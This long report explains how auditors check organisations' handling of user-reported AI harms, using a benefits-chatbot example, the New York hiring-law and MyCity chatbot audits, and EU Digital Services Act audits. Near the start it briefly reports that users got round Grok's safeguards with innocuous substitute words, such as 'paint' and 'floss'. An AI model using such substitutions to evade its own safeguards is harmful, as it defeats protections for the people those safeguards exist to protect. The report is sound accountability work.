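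Companies have started to ask users to help audit their algorithms. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies and worked with them on designs for audit reports and procedures. The practitioners wanted to understand how users experienced harm, find problems their own teams had missed, and get evidence to help them argue for fairness work inside their companies. The last aim suggests that a user's report can matter even if the product team already knows about the fault.

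The practitioners had trouble finding testers with relevant experience and guiding them without passing on the team's own blind spots. They also found that majority votes can hide the bias they are looking for. If 95 of 100 testers see nothing wrong with the caption "church" under a picture of a synagogue, a majority vote will approve it. Some practitioners faced resistance from colleagues who worried about bad publicity, legal trouble or lost profit. All the practitioners had already tried to involve users, so the study cannot show how companies behave when nobody on the staff is interested.

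Deng and colleagues also mention a Twitter competition to find biases in the company's cropping software and an OpenAI contest to find problematic answers from ChatGPT. Such schemes encourage flaw reports, which people can make before anyone gets hurt. For example, X and xAI say users got round Grok's safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". A researcher who discovered this in November 2025 could have reported it without waiting for a victim.

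For that to work, she would need an address where someone reads flaw reports, and some protection while she tests. Without protection, a company might close her account for making forbidden requests, and tests involving sexual images of children could be a crime. The same trick may work on other developers' models. If she tells only xAI, those developers will not know to check.

Some harms affect a community without giving any one person much reason to complain. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) draws on four workshops with 22 public school educators on Oʻahu, Hawaiʻi, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. In one example, ChatGPT described how Hawaiians first welcomed Captain James Cook and how tensions grew before his death, but left out that Cook had tried to kidnap the island's ruling chief and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands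 of Native Hawaiians. A pupil who reads this answer has no injury to report and may not know that anything is missing.

The educators wanted tools that would identify an answer's sources, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and let them flag problems. They also wanted to trace how knowledge had passed from one source to the next, which is important in Hawaiian culture and which an ordinary list of references would not show. Zhao and colleagues conclude that communities should carry out such audits together instead of leaving them to individual users. They acknowledge that the specific harms and designs may not apply elsewhere.

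### Noise, campaigns and unpaid work

Companies have practical reasons to be wary of inviting more reports. If the pharmacy chain makes it easier to contact a pharmacist, it will receive more complaints about delivery times and more angry messages with no details, which will leave pharmacists less time for reports of dangerous advice. The chain can measure how many messages are of this kind by having staff classify a random sample. If one in fifty describes a serious harm, the chain can decide how many staff it needs to read the messages. It cannot do this if it has already closed the channel because it expected few useful reports.

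Organised groups can also flood a channel with reports. Shen and colleagues studied small-business owners who jointly investigated whether Yelp's review filter disadvantaged businesses that did not advertise with the site. The owners had money at stake, which was a reason to check their evidence carefully but not to ignore it. When the pharmacy chain receives 900 identical messages, it should count the separate events they describe. Identical wording is weak evidence of bad faith, since a patient group may have given a template to people who find it hard to write a complaint. Accepting reports only from account holders would keep out some campaigners, but it would also exclude the customer's daughter.

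The objection about unpaid work is harder to answer. Teachers who check AI answers for cultural mistakes are doing quality control for the developer, and Zhao and colleagues note that many already have overwhelming workloads. They also warn that companies may use Indigenous knowledge to train AI without giving anything back. A company can pay testers as it would pay consultants, and let communities decide how it may use their material. Payment may make some people doubt the testers' independence, and someone reporting her own injury needs a short form and a prompt answer more than a fee. In either case, the company still has to do its own tests.

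### Estimating how many reports are missing

An auditor can sometimes estimate the number of missing reports by comparing two lists. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. In an invented example, a company's log lists 3,000 people whom its AI system harmed in one year. A community group has its own list of 200 people, 120 of whom are also in the company's log.

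The company's list therefore includes 60 per cent of the people on the group's list (120 ÷ 200). If it also includes 60 per cent of everyone the company harmed, the total is about 5,000 people (3,000 ÷ 0.6). The two lists together contain 3,080 different people, so about 1,920 are on neither. Because the group's list is short, the overlap could have been somewhat different by chance, and a reasonable range for the total is about 4,500 to 5,600.

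The estimate depends on the two lists being independent, meaning that people on one list are as likely as anyone else to be on the other. This is often untrue. Someone who has the time and confidence to contact a community group will probably also complain to the company, and the group may help its members do so. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, which makes the company's log look more complete than it is and the estimate too low.

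Suppose the group helped 60 of the 120 people complain to the company. Without that help, the log would have contained 2,940 people, 60 of them from the group's list. The same calculation would have produced an estimate of 9,800 (2,940 × 200 ÷ 60), almost twice the original estimate. A similar error arises when people never learn that AI was involved, because they are likely to be missing from both lists.

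Other errors push the estimate up. If people who distrust the company go only to the community group, the overlap between the lists is too small. It is also too small if the auditor fails to recognise "Kate Nowak" and "Katarzyna Nowak" as the same person. If she misses 20 such matches, the overlap falls to 100 and the estimate rises to 6,000. Both lists must also cover the same period and type of harm. The auditor can't do this calculation with the Canadian figures on Grok, because it requires two lists of people, and X counted posts while the campaign group estimated images.

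The auditor needs the community group's consent to compare names. People who fear retaliation may not want the company to see theirs, so she can do the matching herself and give the company only the totals.

If the lists are long enough, she can also repeat the calculation for different groups of people. Suppose the company's log includes 110 of the 150 English speakers on the community list, but only 10 of the 50 people who speak other languages. If the log contains 2,600 English speakers and 400 others in total, she would estimate that the company harmed about 3,500 English speakers and 2,000 others. The second estimate is rough because it depends on only 10 matches, but the results suggest that the company hears from nearly three-quarters of the English speakers it harms and only a fifth of everyone else. Its first step should therefore be to hire people who can read the other languages.

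## How an auditor verifies the response to a reported harm

When a company says it responded to a harm report, it is usually making six claims: that it recorded the report, judged it correctly, answered it in time, put the harm right, found the cause and stopped the harm from happening again. Any of these can be false while the others are true, so an auditor looks for separate evidence of each.

In an invented example, a city's benefits department runs a chatbot for people who claim disability payments. A blind woman loses her payments and has 30 days to appeal. The letter with the deadline is a scanned picture, which her screen-reading software can't read. She asks the chatbot instead, and it tells her she has 60 days. She appeals on day 41, the department rejects the appeal as late, and she loses $900 a month. On 3 March, a disability group emails the department about her and three other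 members who got the same answer. By the end of April, the department has marked the report "resolved" in its log.

| Claim | Evidence an auditor needs | How the log could falsely show "resolved" |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recorded the report | The group's sent email, matched to a log entry for each of the four people | Software merges the email with the group's older complaint about a wheelchair ramp and closes it as a duplicate |
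| Staff judged it correctly | A new judgement by someone who hasn't seen the first | A clerk asks the chatbot once, gets the right deadline and writes "user error" |
| Staff answered in time | The date the group wrote, and the date the woman got an answer she could read | An automatic receipt goes out within a minute and stops the clock |
| The department put the harm right | The appeal file, the payment records and the woman's own account | A clerk asks the appeals office to reopen the case and closes the ticket, but the appeals office does nothing |
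| Engineers found the cause | The pages the chatbot drew on, and a test that makes the error come and go | An engineer writes "AI hallucination" |
| Engineers stopped it recurring | Many runs on the current system, in other words, languages and products | An engineer writes a fixed reply to the woman's exact question |

### What a closed ticket proves

A ticket is an entry in the software that staff use to track reports. A closed ticket proves only that a person or an automatic rule changed its status on a certain date. To learn more, the auditor has to find out what staff mean by "closed".

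The Australian National Audit Office examined complaint handling at the National Disability Insurance Agency, which funds support for disabled Australians. The audit was not about AI, but a company could use the same ticketing rules for complaints about a chatbot. The auditors picked 30 complaints from 2022–23. Staff had closed all 30 and recorded the outcome of 26 as "desired action completed", but 12 of the 30 still needed another team to correct something. At least eight of those 12 must therefore have been among the 26 recorded as completed.

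This can happen without anyone lying, because the agency's staff close a complaint once the complaints officer has done everything in their power, even if another team still has work to do. The officer is then supposed to check that the other team did the work, but the agency did not tell its executives whether such work was finished. The auditors chose the 30 complaints deliberately rather than at random, so they could not apply the proportion to the nearly 29,000 complaints participants made that year. The agency accepted both the auditors' recommendations but disputed their verdict that its complaint handling was only "partly effective".

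### Tracing reports in both directions

The auditor of the benefits department first asks the disability group for its sent emails, and collects other reports from court claims, newspapers and the local ombudsman. She then looks for each report in the department's log. If the group wrote about four people and the log has one entry, staff may have dealt with one appeal and forgotten the other three. She can also use the overlap between the outside reports and the log to make a two-list estimate of missing reports.

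An internal audit at the Australian agency had noted that some complaints went straight to the inboxes of regional teams, and that these teams might keep them in Excel spreadsheets. An auditor who sampled only from the main system would have missed them.

Next, the auditor picks entries from the log and traces each one back to a real person and an original message, to catch entries that should not be there. Suppose staff answered 700 of 1,000 real reports on time, and the log also contains 500 test messages that software answered instantly. The department could report a rate of 80 per cent (1,200 out of 1,500) instead of 70. She also compares each entry with the original wording, since "four people given the wrong appeal deadline" may have been logged as "query about deadlines".

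She also takes the dates from the original messages. The Australian agency aimed to resolve most complaints within 21 days, but it counted from when staff entered the complaint in the system. In one of the sampled cases, staff closed the record and opened a new one because a different team was taking over, which moved the start date by five days. Closing dates can also be unreliable. In Vermont, auditors found that 17 of 45 complaints about utilities lacked an accurate resolution, resolution date or both, according to VermontBiz's *Audit*.

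The auditor should report both the date the department replied and the date the person learned what the reply said, when the two differ. If a benefits officer answers the blind woman on day 12 with another scanned letter, she may not learn what it says until someone from the group reads it to her on day 30. A report that gave only the first date would show that the department met a two-week target but would leave out that she waited a month.

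### Judging cases a second time

To test whether staff judged reports correctly, the auditor asks qualified people to judge a sample again without seeing the first decision. She removes the outcome, the reply and any later notes, because a second reviewer who sees "user error" at the top of the file will be inclined to agree with it. She leaves in everything the first reviewer could have known.

In the blind woman's case, the second reviewer gets the group's email, the chat record and the rules on appeals. He sees that the chatbot gave the wrong deadline and rates the harm as serious. The clerk had relied on the chatbot's answer to one new question and had never opened the chat record.

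The overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose staff and the second reviewer each label 90 per cent of reports "minor" and the rest "serious". If both assigned these labels at random, they would still agree on 82 per cent of reports (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The auditor therefore looks at the reports that staff called minor and the second reviewer called serious, because these disagreements could hurt someone. A third person should judge these reports, since the second reviewer may be wrong.

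The reviewers need to know benefits law, and at least one should know what it is like to use a screen reader. If they vote, the auditor should read the minority's reasons too, since Deng and colleagues found that majority votes can hide bias.

### How many cases to check

An auditor can rarely recheck how staff handled every report. Suppose she checks 59 reports at random from a log of 20,000 and finds no mistakes. If staff had mishandled 5 per cent of all the reports, she would have had slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of finding no mistakes in her sample (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that staff mishandled less than about 5 per cent of the reports.

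If an auditor checks n random cases and finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The size of the log has little effect on this bound as long as the sample is a small part of the log. The last column of the table assumes that 40 of the 20,000 reports concern grave harm, such as someone losing their home.

| Random cases, all handled properly | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that the sample includes a grave case |
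|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 5% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 45% |

Even if the auditor finds no errors in 59 cases, the department could still have mishandled about 990 reports. It could also have mishandled all 40 of the gravest ones without the auditor noticing, because there is an 89 per cent chance that the sample contains none of them. The auditor would have to draw more than 1,400 cases at random for a 95 per cent chance of including even one, so it makes more sense to read all 40 and take a separate random sample of the rest.

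US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors use stricter numbers when they check the records of medical-device makers. For a 5 per cent limit, the FDA's *Sampling Plans* call for 72 clean records instead of 59, which cuts the chance of missing a failure rate that high from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If the inspector finds one failure, the sample must include 115 records to meet the same limit, and if there are two, it must include 157. The instructions add that no violation is "acceptable" just because the table has a column for it. Inspectors may review every record in a set of about 30 or fewer.

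The auditor can read all the grave cases only if they can be found. When the Australian agency reviewed 500 complaints that staff had filed under "dissatisfied with plan", it found 315 in the wrong category. The benefits department's 40 grave cases may therefore be only those that someone labelled as grave. The auditor can search the other 19,960 reports for words such as "evicted" and "hospital", including those that staff closed as duplicates or user errors.

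### Test reports and the New York audit

An auditor can also submit test reports and track how the organisation handles them, as public auditors have done for years. For *Customer Service Tests of Seven Large Agencies Show Mixed Results* (2016), employees of the Office of the District of Columbia Auditor contacted city agencies while posing as members of the public who needed help.

At the benefits department, the auditor might report the wrong deadline by phone, by email and in Spanish, each time as a person with no account. She can see whether staff record, classify and answer each report. She can't test whether the department remedies harm, because nobody has lost any money. She should tell one senior person about the test in advance and withdraw each report before it takes time that a real claimant needs.

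In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, a city law on automated hiring tools. The audit combined test reports with a repeat review. The auditors looked at July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

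The department relied mainly on complaints to find employers who broke the law, and it received only two in those two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, operators put three callers through to the right department, sent eight to the state's labor department, and told one to complain to the employer (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that most of the calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

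Twelve calls is a small sample, so if those calls were typical, the true share of misdirected calls could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. Even 43 per cent would be a serious failure. But misdirected calls alone can't explain why the department received so few complaints. If it received a quarter of all complaints, two complaints would suggest that people made only about eight. Many applicants probably never knew that software had scored them, or didn't know they could complain. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) notes that the department had not checked whether 311 was picking up these complaints.

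The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. They found at least 17 possible violations where the department had found one problem. These involved the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data, and how companies published the results. DLA Piper reports that city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

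The difference between 1 and 17 is too large to dismiss, but the 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several. The auditors were reviewing the department's own evaluation, so they presumably knew its result, and reviewers who expect to find missed problems tend to find more of them. All 32 companies had published bias audits, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

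In its reply, the department said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, since any evidence would have had to come through a hotline that misdirected most test calls or a review that found one problem in 32 companies. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training and better tracking of complaints. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt say it may still look at some of those possible violations.

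With better training and tracking, more calls should reach the department. An auditor can check this by repeating the 12 test calls next year. Those calls will not show why so few people call, which the department chose not to investigate.

### Asking the people who reported

If the benefits department has logged a complaint as "appeal reopened, complainant informed", the auditor can ask the complainant whether she has received her money. The auditor should contact complainants directly, not through the department, and begin with an open question such as "What happened after you wrote?" If the auditor reads out the recorded outcome first, some people will agree with it out of politeness or because they assume the department knows better.

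The auditor needs to speak to people from outside lists as well as from the log. She also needs to use a format each person can manage, so she can't send the blind woman another scanned letter.

The auditor checks what people tell her against records, because memories can be wrong. If the woman says nobody reopened her appeal, the appeals office should have no new hearing date and the payments system should show no arrears. If the payments system shows the department paid her in full, the money may have gone to an old bank account.

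Interviews can also explain entries that look harmless. Staff at the Australian agency closed one of the 30 sampled complaints because they couldn't reach the person who had made it. Separately, people who wrote to the auditors complained that the agency phoned from private numbers, so complainants might not answer. Nothing links the closed complaint to a private number, but "unable to contact" could mean that the person had lost interest or that they didn't answer a call from an unknown number. The auditor can often find out which by phoning the person from a visible number.

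### Running the failure again

The auditor asks the current version of the chatbot the woman's original question to check whether it still gives the wrong deadline. The auditor has to repeat the question many times because a language model's output is partly random, so its answers can vary. If the chatbot is wrong one time in ten, five attempts will all give the right deadline 59 per cent of the time.

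The formula for sampling cases also works for repeated runs. The auditor needs 29 correct answers in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 10 per cent. After 59 correct answers, the rate could still be almost 5 per cent, so if 10,000 people a month ask about appeals, almost 500 of them could be getting the wrong deadline. To rule out an error rate of one in a thousand, she needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row. Software can check that many if it can reliably recognise a wrong deadline.

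The auditor should run the same test on the old version, if the department has kept it. If the old chatbot gave the wrong deadline in only 2 per cent of runs, it would get 20 runs in a row right about two-thirds of the time, so 20 correct answers from the new version would be poor evidence of a repair. The auditor also has to recreate the conditions, including the department's instructions to the chatbot and the earlier part of the conversation. The woman may have mentioned her rent first, which could have steered the chatbot towards the rules for housing benefit.

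Suppose a chatbot wrongly gives a 60-day deadline in answer to a question that isn't about housing, and the organisation attributes the error to "AI hallucination". That term describes the kind of error but doesn't suggest a cause. The auditor asks the engineers which pages the chatbot consulted. If one was a housing page with a 60-day deadline, the engineers can remove it from a test copy of the system and then put it back. If the error disappears when the page is removed and returns when it is restored, that is good evidence that the page contributed. The auditor then asks why the chatbot was searching housing pages and who was supposed to check this.

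New York City had a chatbot on MyCity, its website for public services. In 2024, a lawyer asked it whether tenants could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and it answered "no". Reporters asked the identical question twice, and both answers were drastically different from the one the lawyer got, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The reporters suspected that the city was changing the chatbot. An auditor with the version history could have checked whether engineers had changed it between the questions or the same version was giving different answers.

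The New York City Comptroller, whose office is separate from the state comptroller's, tested the chatbot again for the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The auditors used problem questions from earlier news reports, ordinary questions about city procedures, and questions in other languages. When they asked about rubbish disposal for a restaurant, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer the second time.

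Small changes in wording also changed the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer to a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors wrote "5 year old kid". Even "NYC" and "nyc" produced different results. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities or who speak English as a second language might be worse off as a result. They also noted that they could not estimate from their test results how often the chatbot failed overall.

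The city's technology office replied that the chatbot was over 95 per cent accurate. The auditors objected that this figure left out some of the questions people asked. Using all of them, they calculated weekly accuracy rates of 84.8 to 92.7 per cent for August 2025. The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. That is 71 per cent of the ratings but about 2 per cent of the questions. Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating and many users can't tell when an answer is wrong.

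A repair can also replace one failure with another. The MyCity chatbot had suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with federal housing vouchers, which is illegal in the city. When Brick Underground asked about this on 11 April, the chatbot replied that it didn't know. An engineer could reasonably mark the false answer as fixed, but a tenant with a voucher would still not know her rights. In January 2026, the new mayor planned to shut the chatbot down, as The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026) reported. A shutdown would prevent further wrong answers but would not help people who had already acted on earlier ones.

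For the benefits chatbot, the auditor would therefore vary the woman's question. The auditor might write "they stopped my money, is it too late to complain", ask in Spanish, and call the telephone version. The auditor would also ask about other deadlines and test any other service that uses the same pages. If the chatbot answers only the original question correctly, the engineer has not fixed the underlying fault.

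### When evidence is missing or people disagree

Chat records often contain a diagnosis, an address or facts about somebody else. The auditor can ask people for permission, have someone remove their names, or read the records in a secure room without taking copies. Gomez and colleagues list such "clean rooms" as one option for sensitive material, along with giving auditors different levels of access and limiting how long and how much they can read. Removing personal details can also remove facts needed to understand a case. For example, a reviewer who doesn't know that a woman is blind will wonder why she didn't read a letter. If 35 of 60 people allow the auditor to read their chats, her conclusion covers only those 35. She should not assume the other 25 fared equally well, because people whom the department treated badly may be less willing to trust an auditor.

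If the department has deleted some of the chat records, the auditor can still calculate a range for the failure rate. Suppose she samples 60 cases, 12 of which have no chat record, and finds that staff misjudged 2 of the other 48. If staff judged all 12 correctly, the failure rate in the sample is 3 per cent (2 out of 60). If they misjudged all 12, it is 23 per cent (14 out of 60). She reports the range and explains why the records are missing. It matters whether the department deleted them on a fixed schedule or after it had received the complaints.

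For a single case, a screenshot or a backup may replace the missing record. If nothing survives, the auditor has to disclaim an opinion on whether the clerk judged the case correctly. She may still be able to comment on how he reached his decision. For example, if the department had deleted the chat before he looked at the case, he had no basis for writing "user error".

Even with complete records, the department may deny that the chatbot caused the loss, arguing that the letter contained the right deadline and that some people always appeal late. The auditor can test this argument by comparing people who got the correct deadline from the chatbot with people who got the wrong one. Suppose 10 of the 200 people given the correct deadline appealed late (5 per cent), as did 20 of the 50 given the wrong one (40 per cent). If the groups are otherwise alike, two or three of the 50 would have been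 late anyway, and the wrong answer caused the other 17 or 18 late appeals.

The auditor can't tell which of the 20 people would have been late anyway, and whether the department owes them compensation is for a court to decide. She can conclude that the department's explanation does not fit its own figures. She can also check whether it treated all 20 alike or reopened appeals only for those who had a disability group's support.

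The hardest disagreement may come after the department has done everything it promised. Suppose it reopens the four appeals, pays the arrears and corrects the chatbot, but the disability group says this is not enough, because one member has already lost her flat and the department still sends letters that blind people can't read. The auditor can confirm that the department made the payments and that the chatbot now passes her tests. But unless a law or an earlier promise defines an adequate remedy, she has no basis for deciding that the group is wrong. As with the pharmacy chain's definition of "promptly", she should describe what happened, including what the four people say is still missing, and let readers judge.

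She can reduce this problem by involving the people affected before she chooses her criteria. A New York City government document describes a Resident Audit Committee whose members vote on what the city comptroller's auditors should examine. Audits of public housing under the same comptroller found wrongly calculated rents and hundreds of broken doors and windows. If the disability group had helped set the criteria for the benefits department, one might have been that every claimant can read the letter with the deadline. The auditor could have tested that by opening a sample of letters with a screen reader.

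## What audits of complaint handling under EU platform law have found

Companies rarely publish audits of how they treat people who report harm. The largest public collection comes from the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines. Companies published 19 audit reports under it in 2024 and another 23 in 2025. Most cover social networks, online shops and app stores, not chatbots, but the auditors had to answer questions that would also arise at the pharmacy chain or the benefits department, such as whether a person who reports something gets a reply.

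### What the law requires

The Act's strictest rules apply to services that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, about a tenth of the population. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the European Commission designates these services and enforces the rules against them. Article 37 requires each service's provider to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. If the auditor recommends changes, the provider must explain in writing how it will make them or why it won't.

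Under Article 16, anyone must be able to send the company an electronic notice reporting illegal content. The company must confirm receipt, decide on the notice in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives senders, and people whose posts or accounts the company has restricted, at least six months to complain to the company free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the company must reverse mistakes without undue delay.

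These duties don't cover every report of harm. For example, a chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen could put someone in hospital without being illegal content, and Article 16 would then not apply.

For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" usually means the company complied but could improve something. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

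### Two cycles of results

The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of the platforms, including TikTok in the first cycle, so it has an interest in showing that the audits lead to improvement. Anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
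| All obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| All obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| All obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative on deciding notices properly (Article 16.6) | 36% | 14% |
| Negative on telling senders the decision and their options (Article 16.5) | 15% | 43% |
| Negative on telling complainants the outcome (Article 20.5) | 15% | 24% |

Negative conclusions became less common overall but more common on the duties to tell people what the company had decided. In 2025, about nine of 21 platforms received a negative conclusion on Article 16.5, and about four received a positive one without comments. Across Articles 16 and 20, auditors found late or missing receipts, reporting forms that required a login, and late staff replies to complaints.

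The overall improvement is hard to interpret. The three shares for all obligations add up to 100 per cent, so they leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor withholds what would have been a negative conclusion, the share of negatives falls. The 2025 figures also include four services audited for the first time. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of any service in 2025. However, its auditor reached one conclusion per article, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty in the article, so a single negative conclusion on Article 16 would count six times.

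Google objects to the rule that one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Its accounting firm, EY, found in 2025 that five Google services had met 331 of 352 obligations, or 94 per cent, yet all five received negative overall opinions. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report 2025* (2025) notes that a negative conclusion may concern an isolated event, poor documentation or a fault that staff have already fixed. One of YouTube's negative conclusions was for failing to publish its terms in every official EU language. The objection is reasonable, but the 94 per cent figure has a similar weakness, because it counts the duty to publish a contact address equally with the duty to decide reports properly.

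EY checked 30 notices at Google Maps, Google Play and Google Shopping and found two in which Google had rejected a report without explaining how to challenge the decision. That is 6.7 per cent, just over EY's limit of 5 per cent, so EY's conclusion was negative. With one failure instead of two, Google would have been within the limit. Thirty cases are too few to show whether the true failure rate was above the limit. If the sample was random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 per cent.

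Google says it has fixed the problems behind 18 of the 21 negative conclusions in its audit. It fixed 11 during the audit, and EY assessed those fixes. EY has not assessed the other seven, including the fix for the missing information about challenges, so Google's statement is the only evidence for them until the next audit.

A positive conclusion can also hide a fault that users would notice. From January through May 2025, some people could not report illegal e-books and audiobooks through the Google Play app on Android phones because someone had accidentally turned the option off. EY still gave a positive conclusion with comments because people could report them through other apps or a web form.

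### What the auditors tested

According to Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, EY "inspected a submission" to check whether Facebook confirms receipt of notices, and found that the system had sent a receipt automatically. In its description of the test, EY does not say whether it tried different devices or used test accounts. Holznagel would have liked auditors to send large numbers of notices and watch what happened, as examiners had done under an earlier German law.

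The accounting firm BDO used similar methods in its 2024–25 audit of X, published as *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*. BDO asked staff how they handled complaints, read the instructions for reviewers and inspected further material whose description is redacted in the public version. It confirmed that when X reversed a decision, staff recorded the grounds, restored the post or account on time and told the user. The report does not mention rechecking any complaints that X had rejected, where a wrong decision would stand.

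Both auditors used deadlines set by the companies they were auditing. Meta, which owns Facebook, defined a "timely" response to a complaint as one within 72 hours, and EY used that definition. X allowed itself seven days to confirm receipt of a notice, which its software does automatically, and 24 hours to tell the police about a threat to someone's life.

Holznagel thinks auditors should decide for themselves what the law requires. In its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied the wording of the Digital Services Act and added Meta's definitions where they existed. Its contract with Meta said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. The definitions are still useful to outsiders, who learned through the audit that a Facebook user could commit six infringements in a year before Meta considered them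 frequent enough for a 24-hour block.

Holznagel also criticises how auditors checked compliance with the duty to assess a service's wider risks to society. They mostly checked whether a company had followed a procedure, not whether it had identified the right risks. He is especially critical of their work on recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. EY looked at some of YouTube's code and documentation but declined to give any assurance on how the platform's algorithms were designed, operated or monitored.

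Holznagel had read most but not all of the first-cycle reports, and auditors may have done more testing than their brief descriptions show. KPMG found that auditors disclosed their methods inconsistently in the second-cycle reports. Readers therefore often can't tell whether an auditor looked at one notice or a hundred, which alone makes a positive conclusion hard to rely on.

### Withheld conclusions and X's change of auditor

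In the first audit cycle, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, five of them in Articles 16 and 20. It argued that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might have significant evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel replies that Article 37 makes no exception for investigations, and that EY itself reported that the company had cooperated fully. He considers these missing conclusions illegitimate because they appear where a regulator already suspects a breach.

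Most of the auditors share EY's approach. EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO belong to an industry group, the European Contact Group. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the group advises members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. The group cites the missing evidence, but Albert believes auditors also fear professional or legal trouble if they approve something the Commission later condemns.

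X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow this advice and reached conclusions on duties under investigation. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023. FTI's report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, gave X negative conclusions on its risk assessments, its measures to reduce those risks, its protection of minors and its controls against manipulative design, among other duties.

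FTI, the most critical auditor of the first cycle, found that X might review complaints from high-profile accounts differently, and that X did not always tell advertisers about outside dispute bodies. FTI could not gather enough evidence to answer the central question of whether X decided notices in a timely and objective way. It noted that X regarded some information as commercially or legally privileged, which limited the evidence in some areas.

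Albert reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X hired BDO for the next audit, and BDO withheld conclusions on ten provisions under investigation, including the duties to decide notices properly and to tell senders the result. FTI had given X a positive conclusion on telling senders the result, so the new audit left out a favourable finding as well as unfavourable ones.

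BDO covered 75 provisions and left ten of them open. For another 14, X had reported no relevant cases, so BDO examined only the design of the process and concluded "positive with comments". BDO could test whether the process worked in practice only for the remaining 51.

BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the ten gaps, although it reached no negative conclusion on any single provision. BDO wrote that without them the opinion would have been "positive with comments". In its formal response, X (2025) repeated that statement and stressed that the gaps were due to circumstances beyond its control. X announced no changes because BDO had made no recommendations.

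Albert suspects that X chose BDO because it could expect the firm to withhold its opinions. The sequence of events fits this but does not prove it. The Act allows companies to change auditors, and other EU rules require them to do so from time to time to protect independence. Of the 19 services with two rounds of audits, only X and the online marketplace AliExpress had switched auditors.

Auditors worry that the Commission will contradict their findings, and a later decision on X gives that worry some support. FTI had found that X's public advertisement archive contained the information the Act requires. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the archive lacked essential data and was hard to access, as KPMG notes. FTI and the Commission may have looked at different dates or applied different standards.

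The risk of conflict does not justify leaving out every provision under investigation. An auditor can use the company's records to check whether 30 people received a reply, and does not need the Commission's file. If the dispute is about what the law means, she can state which standard she applied and that the Commission may choose another. FTI similarly stated that its report did not prejudge any official proceedings.

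### HateAid's field test

HateAid's *Rights without reach* describes a test of the same duties from the user's side. HateAid, a German organisation that counsels people who face abuse online, reported 301 pieces of content on five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. Lawyers had reviewed each item beforehand and considered it very likely illegal, for example as incitement to hatred, insult or defamation. HateAid also filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to outside dispute bodies.

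The platforms removed 44 per cent of the items after a first report in 2024 and 47 per cent in 2025. The success rate of complaints against a refusal to remove an item fell from 24 to 7 per cent. After HateAid had tried every available route, 57 per cent of the content was gone.

| Platform | Removed after a report and any complaint, 2024 | Same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 44% |
| Instagram | 52% | 40% |
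| TikTok | 33% | 46% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% |
| X | about 74% | about 74% |

HateAid also found that a Facebook user needed at least 15 clicks to report a threat as illegal, but only five to report it as a breach of Facebook's own rules. YouTube acknowledged every report but never sent a decision on 48 per cent of them in 2024 and 34 per cent in 2025.

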